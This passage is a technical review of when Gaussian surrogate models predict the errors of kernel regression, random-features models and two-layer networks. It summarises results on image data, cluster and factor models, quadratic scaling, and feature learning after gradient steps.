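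However, the means and covariances of the data are not enough to predict these curves. The coefficient of z₁z₂ is the average of y·z₁·z₂, a third-order statistic of label and pixels that would be zero if the label and pixels were jointly Gaussian. The orthogonalisation also uses a third-order average of the pixels, the overlap between He₂(z₁) and z₂. The experiments support the narrower claim that, for these kernels, the pixel covariances describe the inputs well enough once someone has measured how the labels depend on the inputs.

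Measuring the coefficients also takes 80,000 labelled examples, as many as the largest training set for which they are used to predict the results of kernel regression. But the same coefficients can be used for many kernels and settings, and the formula shows which functions of the image a kernel learns first.

### When the eigenvalue formula works

The level coefficients must fall quickly enough that c_ℓ is much larger than γ₁c_(ℓ+1). Otherwise, terms of different degree have similar sizes, and the eigenfunctions cannot be worked out one degree at a time. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, this means that σ² must be much larger than the largest pixel variance. On synthetic Gaussian data with a largest variance of about 0.83, the formula failed once σ fell to about 1.

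Some kernels also need data of high effective dimension, d_eff, which Karkada and colleagues define as (Σγᵢ)²/Σγᵢ². This equals the number of directions if all have the same variance, and it is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. This matters because the formula treats all inputs as having the same length. For Gaussian data, the squared length has a relative spread of √(2/d_eff). Unprocessed CIFAR-5m images have an effective dimension of about 9, at which Gaussian data would have a spread of about 47 per cent.

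The Gaussian kernel still works despite this because it is smooth, but the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ) has a cusp where its two inputs are equal, and it needed an effective dimension of about 20. Karkada and colleagues reached about 21 for SVHN and 40 for ImageNet by partly evening out the variances of the different directions and rescaling each image to the same length. For the Laplace kernel with real labels, the rescaling was necessary for agreement. The successes with this kernel and with the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network were therefore obtained on processed images.

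Finally, the data must be "Gaussian enough". Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted and measured eigenvalues and eigenfunctions on 8,000 samples from each of four datasets, using the same Gaussian kernel. Agreement was best for CIFAR-10 and became steadily worse for SVHN, MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics. The leading coordinates of these datasets also look less Gaussian in that order. Even for the mushrooms, the formula roughly predicted the trend, but it got the numbers wrong. The formula works better on complicated images than on simple ones, and they attribute this to high dimension. But they have no precise measure of "Gaussian enough", and because the four datasets differ in many ways, the comparison cannot establish which property matters.

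Karkada and colleagues obtained a poor result for MNIST, while Loureiro and colleagues obtained accurate ridge regression curves on the same digits. The results differ because Loureiro and colleagues computed the covariances of the features on the real digits, whereas Karkada and colleagues derived them from the pixel covariances by assuming Gaussian pixels. For ridge regression on MNIST, it thus seems to be a good approximation to treat the features as Gaussian, but not the pixels.

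### The order in which networks learn polynomials

Karkada and colleagues also tested whether their eigenvalues are informative about networks that, unlike kernel regression, change their features during training. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 rectified linear units, using new examples at every step. Each network learned a single Hermite polynomial of either synthetic Gaussian inputs or CIFAR-5m images, so the labels were synthetic in both cases. They recorded the training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) needed for the mean squared error to fall to 0.1. They also checked that the first-layer weights had adapted to the directions in the target.

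The training time was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is now the polynomial's predicted eigenvalue. A polynomial with an eigenvalue 100 times smaller took about 10 times as long to learn. In networks rescaled so that their features hardly changed, the time was proportional to 1/λ, as kernel theory predicts, so the same polynomial would take 100 times as long. Feature learning thus reduced the differences in training time between polynomials but kept the order in which they were learned. Changing the depth, width, batch size or learning rate did not affect the square-root relationship.

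The square root is an empirical finding, not derived from the Gaussian model. The experiment measured how quickly networks fit one polynomial at a time from an unlimited supply of examples, so it does not test whether covariances predict test error on real labels after training on a finite dataset.

### Theory from 2026, and the question of text

In *Learning between the peaks*, Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) prove that, for Gaussian inputs and polynomial kernels, the eigenvalue formula becomes exact as the effective dimension goes to infinity. They also prove that the equations for the test error hold for such kernels when the j-th covariance eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−α).

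When α is zero, all directions have equal variance, and kernel regression needs on the order of d² examples to learn the quadratic part of a target. If the variances are unequal, with α at 0.25, and the target depends mostly on the leading directions, on the order of d^1.5 examples are enough to start learning that part. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 examples instead of a million at d = 1,000.

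The new theorem does not fully explain the results on images. Unprocessed CIFAR-5m has an effective dimension of 9, which is far from the infinite limit. If α is above 1, the effective dimension stays bounded however many pixels there are, and the existing bounds determine the eigenvalues only up to constant factors. The formula remains an empirical claim for non-Gaussian inputs.

The evidence in these studies comes almost entirely from images. Rizzi and colleagues cite work showing that correlations between pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) in text also roughly follow a power law. A power-law covariance may therefore be a reasonable model for text, but the eigenvalue formula also requires the leading coordinates to be roughly Gaussian. The mushroom data are a reason for caution because, like text, they consist of discrete categories, and they gave the worst agreement of the four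 datasets.

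## When the Gaussian prediction fails for models with fixed features

In the tests on real images, the Gaussian prediction failed for some combinations of images, labels and losses, and it was often unclear which of the three caused the failure. Most of the known failures can be sorted by checking whether the target signal and the trained model's score are jointly Gaussian on new data. If they are, the order parameters determine the test error. Otherwise, the surrogate usually predicts the wrong error. With squared loss, however, the prediction can be right even when the score is not Gaussian.

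### Where a non-Gaussian score comes from

Different training sets lead to different weights. Write θ̄ for the average of the fitted weights over all possible training sets and δ for the deviation in a particular one. The score of a new input x is then θ̄·x + δ·x. The deviation spreads over very many directions and does not depend on the new input, so δ·x is close to Gaussian even if x is not. Yaakoubi and colleagues conclude that the score behaves like

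θ̄·x + αz,

where z is an independent standard Gaussian variable and α reflects how much the weights vary between training sets. The score is therefore Gaussian exactly when θ̄·x is, so only one direction in the data matters. The derivation relies on their conjectured comparison principle. It also assumes that the fitted weights are asymptotically Gaussian, to which they know of no counterexample.

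In an experiment with two classes of MNIST images, a theory that assumed Gaussian scores predicted the wrong classification performance. Such failures can be more visible with larger training sets, because α usually shrinks as the training set grows, leaving less Gaussian noise to mask the shape of θ̄·x's distribution.

In many models, the inputs are Gaussian given a short list of variables s, such as the cluster an image belongs to. If inputs with a given s have mean m(s) and covariance Σ(s), their scores have mean θ̄·m(s) and variance θ̄·Σ(s)θ̄ + α². The scores of all inputs together can then fail to be Gaussian because their mean or variance depends on s.

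### Clusters and the direction of the target

Pesce and colleagues study when a single Gaussian can replace data that form several Gaussian clusters. A teacher computes the labels from a weighted sum β·x, and the student minimises a convex loss with a ridge penalty. They derive their formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but expect an existing proof for a similar problem to extend to theirs.

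A single Gaussian is enough if the teacher's direction is unrelated to the cluster centres, the clusters share a covariance matrix, and the loss and labelling rule are symmetric under a change of sign. The positions of the centres then do not affect the training or test error. The student's average weights θ̄ follow the teacher's weights β, so if β has no component along the line between two centres, neither does θ̄. The score therefore has the same mean in both clusters, and the shared covariance gives it the same variance. A teacher with a random direction meets the first condition, because in high dimension a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any fixed one.

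Coin-flip labels are an extreme case because they are unrelated to the inputs. Gerace and colleagues proved in 2022 that the training loss for such labels has the same limit on a Gaussian mixture as on a single Gaussian, and Pesce and colleagues recover this result by letting the label noise grow without bound. No model can predict coin flips, so the result concerns how well a model can memorise its training set. On Gaussian data, a linear classifier can fit coin-flip labels perfectly up to about two examples per dimension, and the threshold is higher for noisy labels that contain some signal. According to Pesce and colleagues, these thresholds are the same for clusters that share a covariance, provided the teacher is unrelated to the clusters.

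The errors change if the teacher lines up with the centres. Take two equally likely clusters with centres m and −m and identity covariance, a linear teacher with noise variance σ², and a student that uses ridge regression. Write γ = ‖m‖², and let h = 1/(1 + κ) be the share of each true coefficient that the student would recover on average without clusters, where κ is the effective penalty. Pesce and colleagues find that the training and test errors are those of a single Gaussian with identity covariance, multiplied by

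1 − (m·β)²A, with A = (1 − h)²(γh² + 2h − 1) / [(σ² + (1 − h)²‖β‖²)(1 + γh)²].

The term (m·β)² measures how closely the teacher lines up with the centres. With 1.2 samples per dimension and the penalty used in the simulations, h is 0.5. In that case, if the labels have no noise, β is a unit vector along m, and γ is 4, then the factor is 5/9 and the test error falls from 0.32 to 0.18. For small h, the correction changes sign and the clusters increase the error. The correction disappears when the penalty tends to zero and there are more samples than dimensions, because h is then 1.

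The formula above also follows exactly from the ridge regression equations for Gaussian data. The gap between the centres raises the variance of the pooled data along m from 1 to 1 + γ. In the example, κ is 1, so the student leaves 1/36 of a label variance of 5 unexplained, compared with 1/4 of a label variance of 1 without clusters. For ridge regression, the correction arises because the Gaussian used for comparison has the covariance of one cluster. A Gaussian with the covariance of the pooled data would predict the right error.

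A Gaussian surrogate that matches the pooled covariance of clustered data can still give the wrong error when the loss depends on the whole distribution of the model's score, because the surrogate's score has one centre instead of one per cluster. In simulations with 500 dimensions, Pesce and colleagues found that even a small correlation between the teacher and the cluster centres made the errors of both ridge and logistic regression differ from their Gaussian predictions.

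### A random scale shared by all coordinates

Clusters with different covariance matrices can cause a failure even when their centres coincide. Suppose that each input is a standard Gaussian vector times a contrast c, where c² is 0.1 for half of the inputs and 1.9 for the rest. The pooled data have mean zero and identity covariance. For a linear teacher with noise variance σ² and least squares without a penalty, the leave-one-out argument gives a test error of σ²(1 + t), where t solves

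E[c²t/(1 + c²t)] = 1/r

and r is the number of samples per dimension, here above 1. If c is always 1, then t = 1/(r − 1), as in the standard formula. At two samples per dimension, the surrogate therefore predicts a test error of 2σ². With the two contrasts, t is 2.29 and the test error is 3.29σ².

The faint examples have as much label noise as the others but much less signal, so the training set is less informative than you would expect from its size. The prediction fails here even with squared loss and a linear teacher, although Yaakoubi and colleagues found that only means and covariances matter for that combination. Their result assumes that the length of an input hardly varies between examples, and a random contrast violates that assumption.

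Statisticians often use a random scale of this kind to model heavy-tailed data. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) reviews several results about it. Noureddine El Karoui found that when inputs have independent coordinates multiplied by a shared random scale, the error of ridge-penalised regression depends on the distribution of the scale but not on that of the coordinates. Adomaityte and colleagues considered two classes with opposite centres, in which all coordinates of an example share a random variance a. The classification error depends on the whole distribution of a, but a Gaussian surrogate for each class retains only its average. If that average is infinite, no matching Gaussian exists. Examples with the same a are Gaussian within each class, so the problem can be solved by treating the data as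 a mixture over scales.

### Real images with a random teacher

Loureiro and colleagues' test on greyscale CIFAR-10 did not show whether the images or the real labels caused the mismatch. Pesce and colleagues used real images with labels from a random linear teacher, so any failure had to come from the images.

The first experiments passed images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 through random features with an erf, tanh or sign activation. The teacher computed noisy labels from these features. When the penalty was close to zero, the training and test errors of both ridge and logistic regression matched the formulas for a Gaussian with identity covariance. The identity matrix is enough here because, without a penalty, a linear change of coordinates does not alter the model's predictions. With larger penalties, a Gaussian with the measured covariance gave the right errors for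 ridge regression on CIFAR-10 and for logistic regression on MNIST.

The training errors of ridge regression on three other versions of greyscale CIFAR-10 still followed the Gaussian formula, but the test errors clearly differed from it. The three versions were the raw pixels, the outputs of a wavelet scattering transform, and orthogonal random projections.

The agreement in training error is weak evidence for Gaussian equivalence, because it holds for almost any inputs. With a linear teacher, no penalty and more samples than dimensions, the training error is on average (n − d)/n times the noise variance σ² for any inputs with d linearly independent coordinates. The example with two contrasts also has a training error of σ²/2 at two samples per dimension, as the surrogate predicts. The test error depends on more than n, d and σ², so it is a better test of equivalence.

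The images alone can therefore make the prediction fail. Pesce and colleagues suspect that the raw images behave like clusters with unequal covariances and that the random features even out the covariances. The features' activation functions may help, since all three are bounded. The sign function, for example, removes differences in overall scale, because multiplying all of an image's pixel values by the same positive number does not change the output.

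### One Gaussian for each class

Real class labels usually line up with clusters in the data, a difficulty that a random teacher avoids. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a surrogate that has a separate Gaussian for each class or cluster. The label may depend on the cluster, on a few weighted sums of the input, and on noise.

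Their main assumption is that the central limit condition of Montanari and Saeed holds within each cluster. Even the least Gaussian score that training could produce must become Gaussian among the inputs of one cluster. The distribution of scores over all inputs can still have several peaks. Under this condition and some technical assumptions, they prove that the training error has the same limit for the original data and for the Gaussian mixture.

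The mixture also works better than a single Gaussian for yes-or-no labels. In the earlier example, where a single Gaussian overestimates the misclassification rate, the mixture would predict the correct value, about 9 per cent.

Dandi and colleagues illustrated the result with a conditional GAN, a generator that produces images of a requested class. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST, computed 1,176 random tanh features of each generated image, and fitted ridge and logistic regressions to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes. The training and test errors matched those for a mixture of ten Gaussians, one per class, with the same means and covariances as the features of each class.

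Mai and Liao object that one cannot check the central limit condition from the data's distribution, and they analyse a simple model in which the condition can fail.

### A single non-Gaussian factor

In their linear factor model, an input with label y = ±1 is a sum over p fixed directions,

x = Σₖ (y sₖ + eₖ)vₖ,

where the eₖ are independent noise variables with mean zero, variance one and a symmetric distribution. A small, fixed number of factors have sₖ above zero and carry information about the label. The others are pure noise. If all the eₖ are Gaussian, the model is a mixture of two Gaussians with opposite means and the same covariance.

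Training puts substantial weight on the informative directions and spreads the rest thinly over the noise directions. The many noise factors add up to a Gaussian contribution, whatever their individual distributions, but the eₖ of each informative factor still contributes noticeably to the score. Mai and Liao demonstrated this with 200 factors, one of them informative, and 600 training examples. When the informative factor had Gaussian noise and the other 199 had uniform noise, the scores had the same distribution as for the Gaussian mixture. When only the informative factor had uniform noise, the distributions differed.

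Mai and Liao prove that the training and test accuracies equal those of the Gaussian mixture if and only if the noise in every informative factor is Gaussian. For example, suppose there is one informative factor with s = √2 and noise e of +1 or −1, and the trained score is proportional to √2 y + e + τz, where z is standard Gaussian. With τ = 0.25, the classifier's error is 2.4 per cent, but the Gaussian mixture predicts 8.5 per cent. With τ = 1, the error is 17.4 per cent and the mixture predicts 15.9 per cent, so the mixture can either overestimate or underestimate the error.

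Mai and Liao also compare a classifier trained on the factor data with one trained on the Gaussian mixture, using the same test examples for both. They prove that the two are equally accurate in the limit if and only if the informative noise is Gaussian or the loss is squared. With squared loss, the equations for the fitted weights involve only the means and variances of the eₖ, so the two classifiers have the same error rate on the factor data. That rate still differs from their error rate on Gaussian test data.

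This insensitivity of squared loss does no harm on Gaussian mixtures, for which earlier work had proved squared loss optimal, but it can increase the error rate on other data. Suppose two factors are informative, with s₁ = 1.5 and s₂ = 0.5, and training data is unlimited. Squared loss gives them weights in the ratio 3 to 1. If both have Gaussian noise, this is the best linear rule, with an error rate of 5.7 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for the stronger factor alone. If the stronger factor's noise, e₁, is instead +1 or −1, that factor always has the sign of the label, because 1.5 is larger than 1, so a classifier that uses only that factor makes no mistakes. Logistic loss can produce such a classifier. Squared loss still gives weights in the ratio 3 to 1, and the resulting classifier gets 1.1 per cent of cases wrong.

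Mai and Liao found the same pattern with these signal strengths, 200 dimensions and 800 training examples. Logistic regression was more accurate than squared loss with its best penalty when e₁ was +1 or −1, but not when e₁ was Gaussian. Which loss is best for a given non-Gaussian distribution remains an open question.

### Gaussian inputs with quadratic features

The equivalence can also fail when the inputs are exactly Gaussian and the first layer is random, as Hu and Lu's theorem assumes. Wen and colleagues show this under quadratic scaling, where the numbers of samples and features grow as d² rather than d.

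Their simplest example uses all degree-two Hermite polynomials of the input as features, namely (xᵢ² − 1)/√2 for each coordinate and xᵢxⱼ for each pair. With d = 50 there are 1,275 of them. A weighted sum of these features corresponds to a symmetric matrix of weights B, and one can write it in terms of the eigenvalues bᵢ of B as

Σ bᵢ(gᵢ² − 1)/√2,

where the gᵢ are the input's coordinates along the eigenvectors and are independent standard Gaussian variables. If the bᵢ² add up to one, the sum has variance one and a fourth moment of 3 + 12 Σ bᵢ⁴. When B spreads its weight evenly over 50 eigenvectors, the fourth moment is 3.24, close to the Gaussian value of 3. When B has a single nonzero eigenvalue, it is 15. By a theorem of David Nualart and Giovanni Peccati, such sums become Gaussian in the limit exactly when their fourth moment tends to 3.

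Suppose now that the label is itself a weighted sum of this kind. With a number of samples proportional to d², ridge regression recovers a fixed share of the true weight matrix, plus an error that spreads thinly over all directions. The score is therefore a multiple of the label plus Gaussian noise. If the true matrix also spreads its weight over many eigenvectors, label and score are jointly Gaussian in the limit and the surrogate is correct. If the label is ((u·x)² − 1)/√2 for a single direction u of length one, the score behaves like

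a(G² − 1)/√2 + τz, with G = u·x,

where a and τ are constants and z is an independent standard Gaussian variable. The square of a Gaussian variable has a chi-squared distribution. The label and its part of the score have a scaled and shifted version of that distribution, which never falls below −0.71 and has a long upper tail.

If the label and score have a correlation of 0.8, their signs disagree in about 24 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for a jointly Gaussian pair with the same correlation. The squared error is the same for both pairs.

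Wen and colleagues tested the effect in random features models with rectified linear units, 50 input dimensions, n/d² = 0.5 (1,250 training examples) and λ = 0.001. One target was a function of a single direction,

1 + 2He₂(u·x) + He₃(u·x),

where He₃ is the normalised cubic Hermite polynomial. The other had quadratic and cubic parts of the same size but with random coefficients, so that they spread over all directions. If the theorist takes the label itself as the signal, the Gaussian surrogate is identical for both targets. They combined two training losses with two measures of test error:

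| Training loss | Test error | Gaussian prediction, random polynomial | Gaussian prediction, single direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Correct | Correct |
| Squared | Misclassification | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Squared | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Misclassification | Correct | Wrong |

The Gaussian prediction is accurate when both training and testing use squared loss, which agrees with the theorems for ridge regression. It gets the squared error wrong after training with hinge loss because the non-Gaussian part of the score then changes the fitted weights.

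### Keeping the special direction in the surrogate

Wen and colleagues repair the prediction with a surrogate that leaves u·x as it is and replaces only the rest of the data with Gaussian variables. In this conditional Gaussian model, the j-th hidden unit becomes

μ₀ + μ₁(wⱼ·u)(u·x) + c₂(wⱼ·u)² He₂(u·x) + Gaussian remainder,

where μ₀, μ₁ and c₂ are the constant, linear and quadratic Hermite coefficients of the activation function. The remainder is independent of u·x and has the covariance of everything else in the features. The label still comes from the actual value of u·x.

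The size of the quadratic term explains why the failure appears under quadratic scaling and not in the proportional limit. Each (wⱼ·u)² is only about 1/d, but a student can combine the p hidden units. If the student's weight vector has length one, the largest possible coefficient of He₂(u·x) in its score is about √(3p)/d times c₂. This goes to zero when p grows in proportion to d, but not when p grows as d².

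If the label depends on several special directions, the surrogate has to keep all of them, along with the quadratic polynomials in them. One direction adds one non-Gaussian component and three directions add six. These numbers don't depend on d, so theorists can still apply their Gaussian methods to the remainder. If no part of the label depends on a fixed number of special directions, the conditional model reduces to the ordinary surrogate. To use the conditional model, a theorist needs to know how the label depends on these directions, as well as the label's covariances with the features.

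Wen and colleagues prove that the random features model and the conditional model have the same limiting training error. They prove the same for the test error if the loss also curves upwards by at least a minimum amount over the relevant range. The theorems assume a smooth loss, a polynomial activation function whose linear coefficient shrinks slowly as d grows, and a penalty that does not vanish too quickly. Hinge loss and rectified linear units do not satisfy these assumptions, but the conditional model's predictions also agreed with simulations that used them.

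The conditional model also predicts when a random features classifier can fit all its training labels. In simulations with 50 dimensions and n = 0.45d², Wen and colleagues generated noisy class labels from a function of one direction and varied the signal strength and number of hidden units. The conditional model correctly located the boundary between success and failure, but the ordinary surrogate did not. For purely random labels, the classifier needed about half as many hidden units as examples, which matches the threshold of two examples per dimension for linear classifiers.

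In another simulation, the class depended on whether u·x lay between −1 and 1, so the true boundary was two parallel hyperplanes. With d = 30 and n = 2.5d², the conditional model predicted how the probability of each output changed across those hyperplanes.

Wen and colleagues left the explicit error formulas to a companion paper and the theory for larger sample sizes to another, both listed as in preparation in December 2025. They expect that when the numbers of samples and features grow as d³ or faster, the surrogate will also have to keep some of the label's quadratic and higher-order components, because a student then has enough data to learn non-Gaussian functions of them.

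## Networks that learn their own features

Training a network's first layer can make the Gaussian surrogate fail even when the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and n, p and d grow in proportion. Means and covariances fully describe these inputs, so the error must come from how the surrogate models the hidden units.

### The linear limit of random features

In the proportional limit, a random features model learns at most the linear part of its target. Each hidden unit of the surrogate is linear in x apart from independent noise, so for any readout weights the prediction has the form A + B·x + noise. Now write the target as

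f(x) = f₀ + f₁ β*·x + N(x),

where β* has length one and the nonlinear part N(x) is uncorrelated with x and has mean zero. The cross terms in the squared error vanish, which leaves

E[(f₀ − A + (f₁β* − B)·x)²] + E[N(x)²] + E[noise²].

No choice of A and B brings this below E[N(x)²]. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) gives the same lower bound for the neural tangent kernel and for kernels that depend only on the inner product or distance between two inputs.

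For a teacher that outputs tanh(β*·x), the bound is 0.027, or 7 per cent of the target's mean square. It is 15 per cent for a sine and 36 per cent for the sign function. Multiplying n and p by any fixed factor does not lower the bound.

### One gradient step

To go beyond frozen features while keeping the mathematics manageable, Ba and colleagues let the first layer take a single gradient step. The network is

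f̂(x) = (1/√p) Σ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x),

with random weight vectors wⱼ of length about one and random readout weights aⱼ of size about 1/√p. The step reduces the squared loss on n examples while the aⱼ stay fixed. Ridge regression then fits a new readout to fresh examples. The fresh examples matter for the proofs, because they are independent of the updated first layer.

With learning rate η, the step adds to wⱼ the vector

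η aⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)) σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ.

Two approximations simplify this. The initial output f̂ is close to zero because the readout weights are small and have random signs. The slope σ′ has average μ₁, the linear Hermite coefficient of σ, and its variation around that average contributes little. The update is therefore approximately

η μ₁ aⱼ β̂, where β̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

All hidden units move along the same line, by amounts proportional to their readout weights. The matrix of updates is therefore close to a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. Ba and colleagues prove that the relative error of this approximation is at most of order log²n/√n.

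The direction β̂ estimates f₁β*, the linear part of the target. For a target with mean zero and label noise of variance σ_ε², Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the squared cosine of the angle between β̂ and β* as

f₁² / (f₁² + (d/n)(E[f(x)²] + σ_ε²)).

For a noiseless tanh teacher, the cosine is 0.69 with one example per input dimension and 0.89 with four. If the target has no linear part, as in (β*·x)² − 1, β̂ contains only noise in this limit and the step does not help.

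The learning rate determines whether the surrogate survives:

| Learning rate η | Distance each unit moves | What the readout can learn along β̂ | Model that gives the right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | About p^(−1/2) | Linear functions | Ordinary Gaussian surrogate |
| p^α, with α between 0 and 1/4 | About p^(α−1/2) | Linear functions | Surrogate plus a linear term |
| p^α, with α between 1/4 and 1/3 | About p^(α−1/2) | Quadratics | Surrogate plus linear and quadratic terms |
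| Proportional to √p | Comparable to its length | More general nonlinear functions | Surrogate with coefficients that depend on the input |

Papers that scale the gradient differently give the learning rates for the same steps as different powers of d. For instance, Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024) write the smallest of these learning rates as √d and the largest as d in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*.

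### Small steps

With a constant learning rate and 10,000 hidden units, each weight vector moves by about 1 per cent of its length. The vectors therefore remain nearly orthogonal, as the proof for random features requires. Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence, and therefore the linear limit, still holds for ridge regression after any fixed number of steps of this size, if the activation function is odd and the teacher depends on one direction.

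The test error can still fall, because the updated features represent β* more strongly and the readout therefore learns the linear part of the target from fewer examples. Ba and colleagues prove that one step always lowers the error if the activation function and the target both have a linear part. The gain vanishes when the hidden layer is very wide compared with the input.

The equivalence can hold even when learning visibly changes the weights. Above a threshold learning rate, one singular value of the first-layer weight matrix separates from the rest, and its singular vector lines up with β*. Their formula gives a threshold of about 2.4 for a tanh student and a noiseless tanh teacher, with as many hidden units as inputs and four examples per input dimension. The surrogate predicts the error correctly both below and above this threshold.

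In simulations with 512 input dimensions, the Gaussian predictions matched the measured errors over 50 small steps. The theorem does not cover cases where the number of steps grows with the training set, and Ba and colleagues found that the equivalence can fail after longer training.

### Learning one polynomial degree at a time

Moniri and colleagues study learning rates that grow as p^α with α between 0 and 1/2. After the step, the input to unit j is wⱼ·x plus a shift

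sⱼ = η μ₁ aⱼ β̂·x,

whose size is about p^(α−1/2). Expanding σ(wⱼ·x + sⱼ) in powers of the shift gives terms proportional to (β̂·x)ᵏ. Each such term adds a rank-one matrix to the table of features, which has one row per example and one column per hidden unit.

The entries of the k-th matrix have size p^(k(α−1/2)), and its one nonzero singular value is therefore about p^(1+k(α−1/2)). The largest singular value of the untrained features, with their mean removed, is about √p. The k-th term stands out from them when

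α > (k − 1)/(2k),

which gives thresholds of 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 for the first four degrees. The thresholds approach 1/2 as the degree increases.

The corrected model keeps the terms that stand out and replaces only the untrained features with Gaussian ones. Moniri and colleagues prove that, for ridge regression, its limiting training and test errors match the real network's. These errors can drop when the learning rate crosses a threshold, but do not depend on the learning rate between thresholds. The drop at the 1/4 threshold depends on both the quadratic and linear coefficients of the target. The linear coefficient matters because the gradient step recovers the direction β* from the target's linear part.

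Moniri and colleagues illustrated this with two targets with the same linear part and the same total label variance. The rest of the variance was noise for one target and a quadratic function of β*·x for the other. With 1,000 examples, 500 hidden units and 300 inputs, the errors for the two targets fell together as α rose to about 1/4. Beyond that they separated, because only the second target had a quadratic part to learn. At this size, the thresholds at 1/4 and 1/3 correspond to learning rates of only 5.6 and 10, so one shouldn't expect sharp jumps in practice. They also note that convergence to the limit can be slow.

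### Steps as large as the weights

When η is proportional to √p, the shift no longer shrinks as the network grows. Let κ be the projection of the input onto the learned direction, scaled to have variance one. Unit j then computes σ(wⱼ·x + rⱼκ), where rⱼ is of order one.

As a result, the weight vectors are no longer nearly orthogonal. If two units both have rⱼ = 1, the cosine between their updated weight vectors is about 1/2 and the correlation between their cubic parts is 1/8. For random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the correlation between cubic parts typically has a magnitude of 0.00003. Independent noise is a poor replacement for cubic parts this strongly correlated.

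The readout can use these shared parts to learn nonlinear functions of κ. If it averages many units with the same shift r, the random sums wⱼ·x act as a Gaussian variable z, and the readout's output is the average of σ(z + rκ) over z. For the activation function σ = erf and r = √3, this average is exactly erf(κ). A student can therefore reproduce an erf teacher once it has found the teacher's direction.

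Ba and colleagues use this construction to prove that, when student and teacher both use erf and n/d is large enough, the test error after one large step is at most of order d/n and so falls below the linear bound. They prove that the error can also fall below the bound when both use tanh. But the general theorem only limits the error to about ten times that of the best such average when n/d is large, so it does not establish an advantage for every pair of functions.

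Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*, calculate the error itself. They start all readout weights at the same value, so every unit has the same shift r, and replace the unit's output with

μ₀(κ) + μ₁(κ) wⱼ·x + μ₂(κ) zⱼ.

This has the form of the ordinary surrogate, but its coefficients come from the shifted activation σ(t + rκ). At any fixed κ, the hidden units behave like random features and the Gaussian replacement works. As κ varies across inputs, μ₀(κ) changes nonlinearly, and the readout can use it to fit nonlinear functions of κ. The model is still linear in directions orthogonal to the learned one. The conditional model of Wen and colleagues similarly retains a special direction, but for frozen features under quadratic scaling.

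In simulations with 2,000 input dimensions, the calculated errors closely matched those of real two-layer networks after one training step. For a sine teacher, the error with untrained features stayed well above the linear bound of 0.064, whereas networks with a trained first layer could go below it.

After one step, the network is still limited in what it can express. With equal initial readout weights, the student's dependence on κ is a combination of two functions, μ₀(κ) and κμ₁(κ). Such a combination generally cannot match the target, so some error remains even if the step finds β* perfectly. Each additional initial readout value adds two more functions. Dandi and colleagues tested this with a rectified linear student and a tanh teacher, and found much lower error with two or four initial values than with one.

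Cui and colleagues use the non-rigorous replica method and treat everything in the update except its rank-one part as random. Dandi and colleagues prove the resulting formula for first-step batches that grow at least as fast as d^(1+ε) for some positive ε. If the batch grows only in proportion to d, they find that the rest of the update has a directional structure that the simpler model omits. They also calculate how the large step changes the eigenvalues of the feature covariance. In their example, the main group of eigenvalues spreads out and develops a longer tail, as researchers had already observed in trained networks.

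### Several directions and several steps

Many targets depend on more than one direction. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single step with a number of examples proportional to d can find only one of them. It also proves a conditional form of Gaussian equivalence for this case. If the network has learned x₁, the readout can fit any part of the target that is linear in the remaining coordinates when x₁ is held fixed, to the extent that the functions of x₁ available to it allow.

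They compared the targets x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₁ + x₂x₃ in simulations with 256 input dimensions. The first step finds x₁ in both cases. The product x₁x₂ is linear in x₂ when x₁ is fixed, so a wide network could fit it, with far lower error than random features. The product x₂x₃ stays quadratic when x₁ is fixed, and the step brought no such improvement. Random features would need on the order of d² examples and hidden units to learn either product.

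Further steps can find more directions if each step uses a new batch of order d examples. With the known directions held fixed, the next step learns any direction on which the target then depends linearly. Dandi and colleagues describe this as a staircase. Two similar targets show how much it depends on the form of the function:

- For x₁ + x₂ + x₁² − x₂², the first step learns the direction of x₁ + x₂. The quadratic part equals (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂), which is linear in x₁ − x₂ once x₁ + x₂ is fixed, so the second step learns the remaining direction.
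- For x₁ + x₂ + x₁² + x₂², the quadratic part equals half of (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)². It depends on x₁ − x₂ only through its square, so no fixed number of steps learns that direction.

The theorem about repeated steps assumes polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of hidden units, so it describes the directions the weights align with but does not provide a surrogate for a wide network. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) analyses a second step when the width grows in proportion to d. The first step adds at most one outlier to the singular values of the weight matrix. The second step can add several, depending on its size, and these outliers correspond to newly learned directions.

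Results for other architectures use the same kind of conditioning. *How Data Mixing Shapes In-Context Learning* (2025) studies transformers that predict a label from examples supplied in their input. The input comes from one of several data sources and passes through a nonlinear layer. Given the source and the projections onto a few special directions, a Gaussian feature map produces the same error as that layer.

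Several proofs of equivalence for deeper networks concern random, frozen layers. According to *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (2025), the existing proofs all require the features or training points to be at most weakly correlated. This requirement is an obstacle even for frozen features when the training data include the target's derivatives as well as its values, because the network's output and its derivatives depend on the same weighted sums of the input. The paper obtains only partial results for this case.

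### Inputs with a few strong directions

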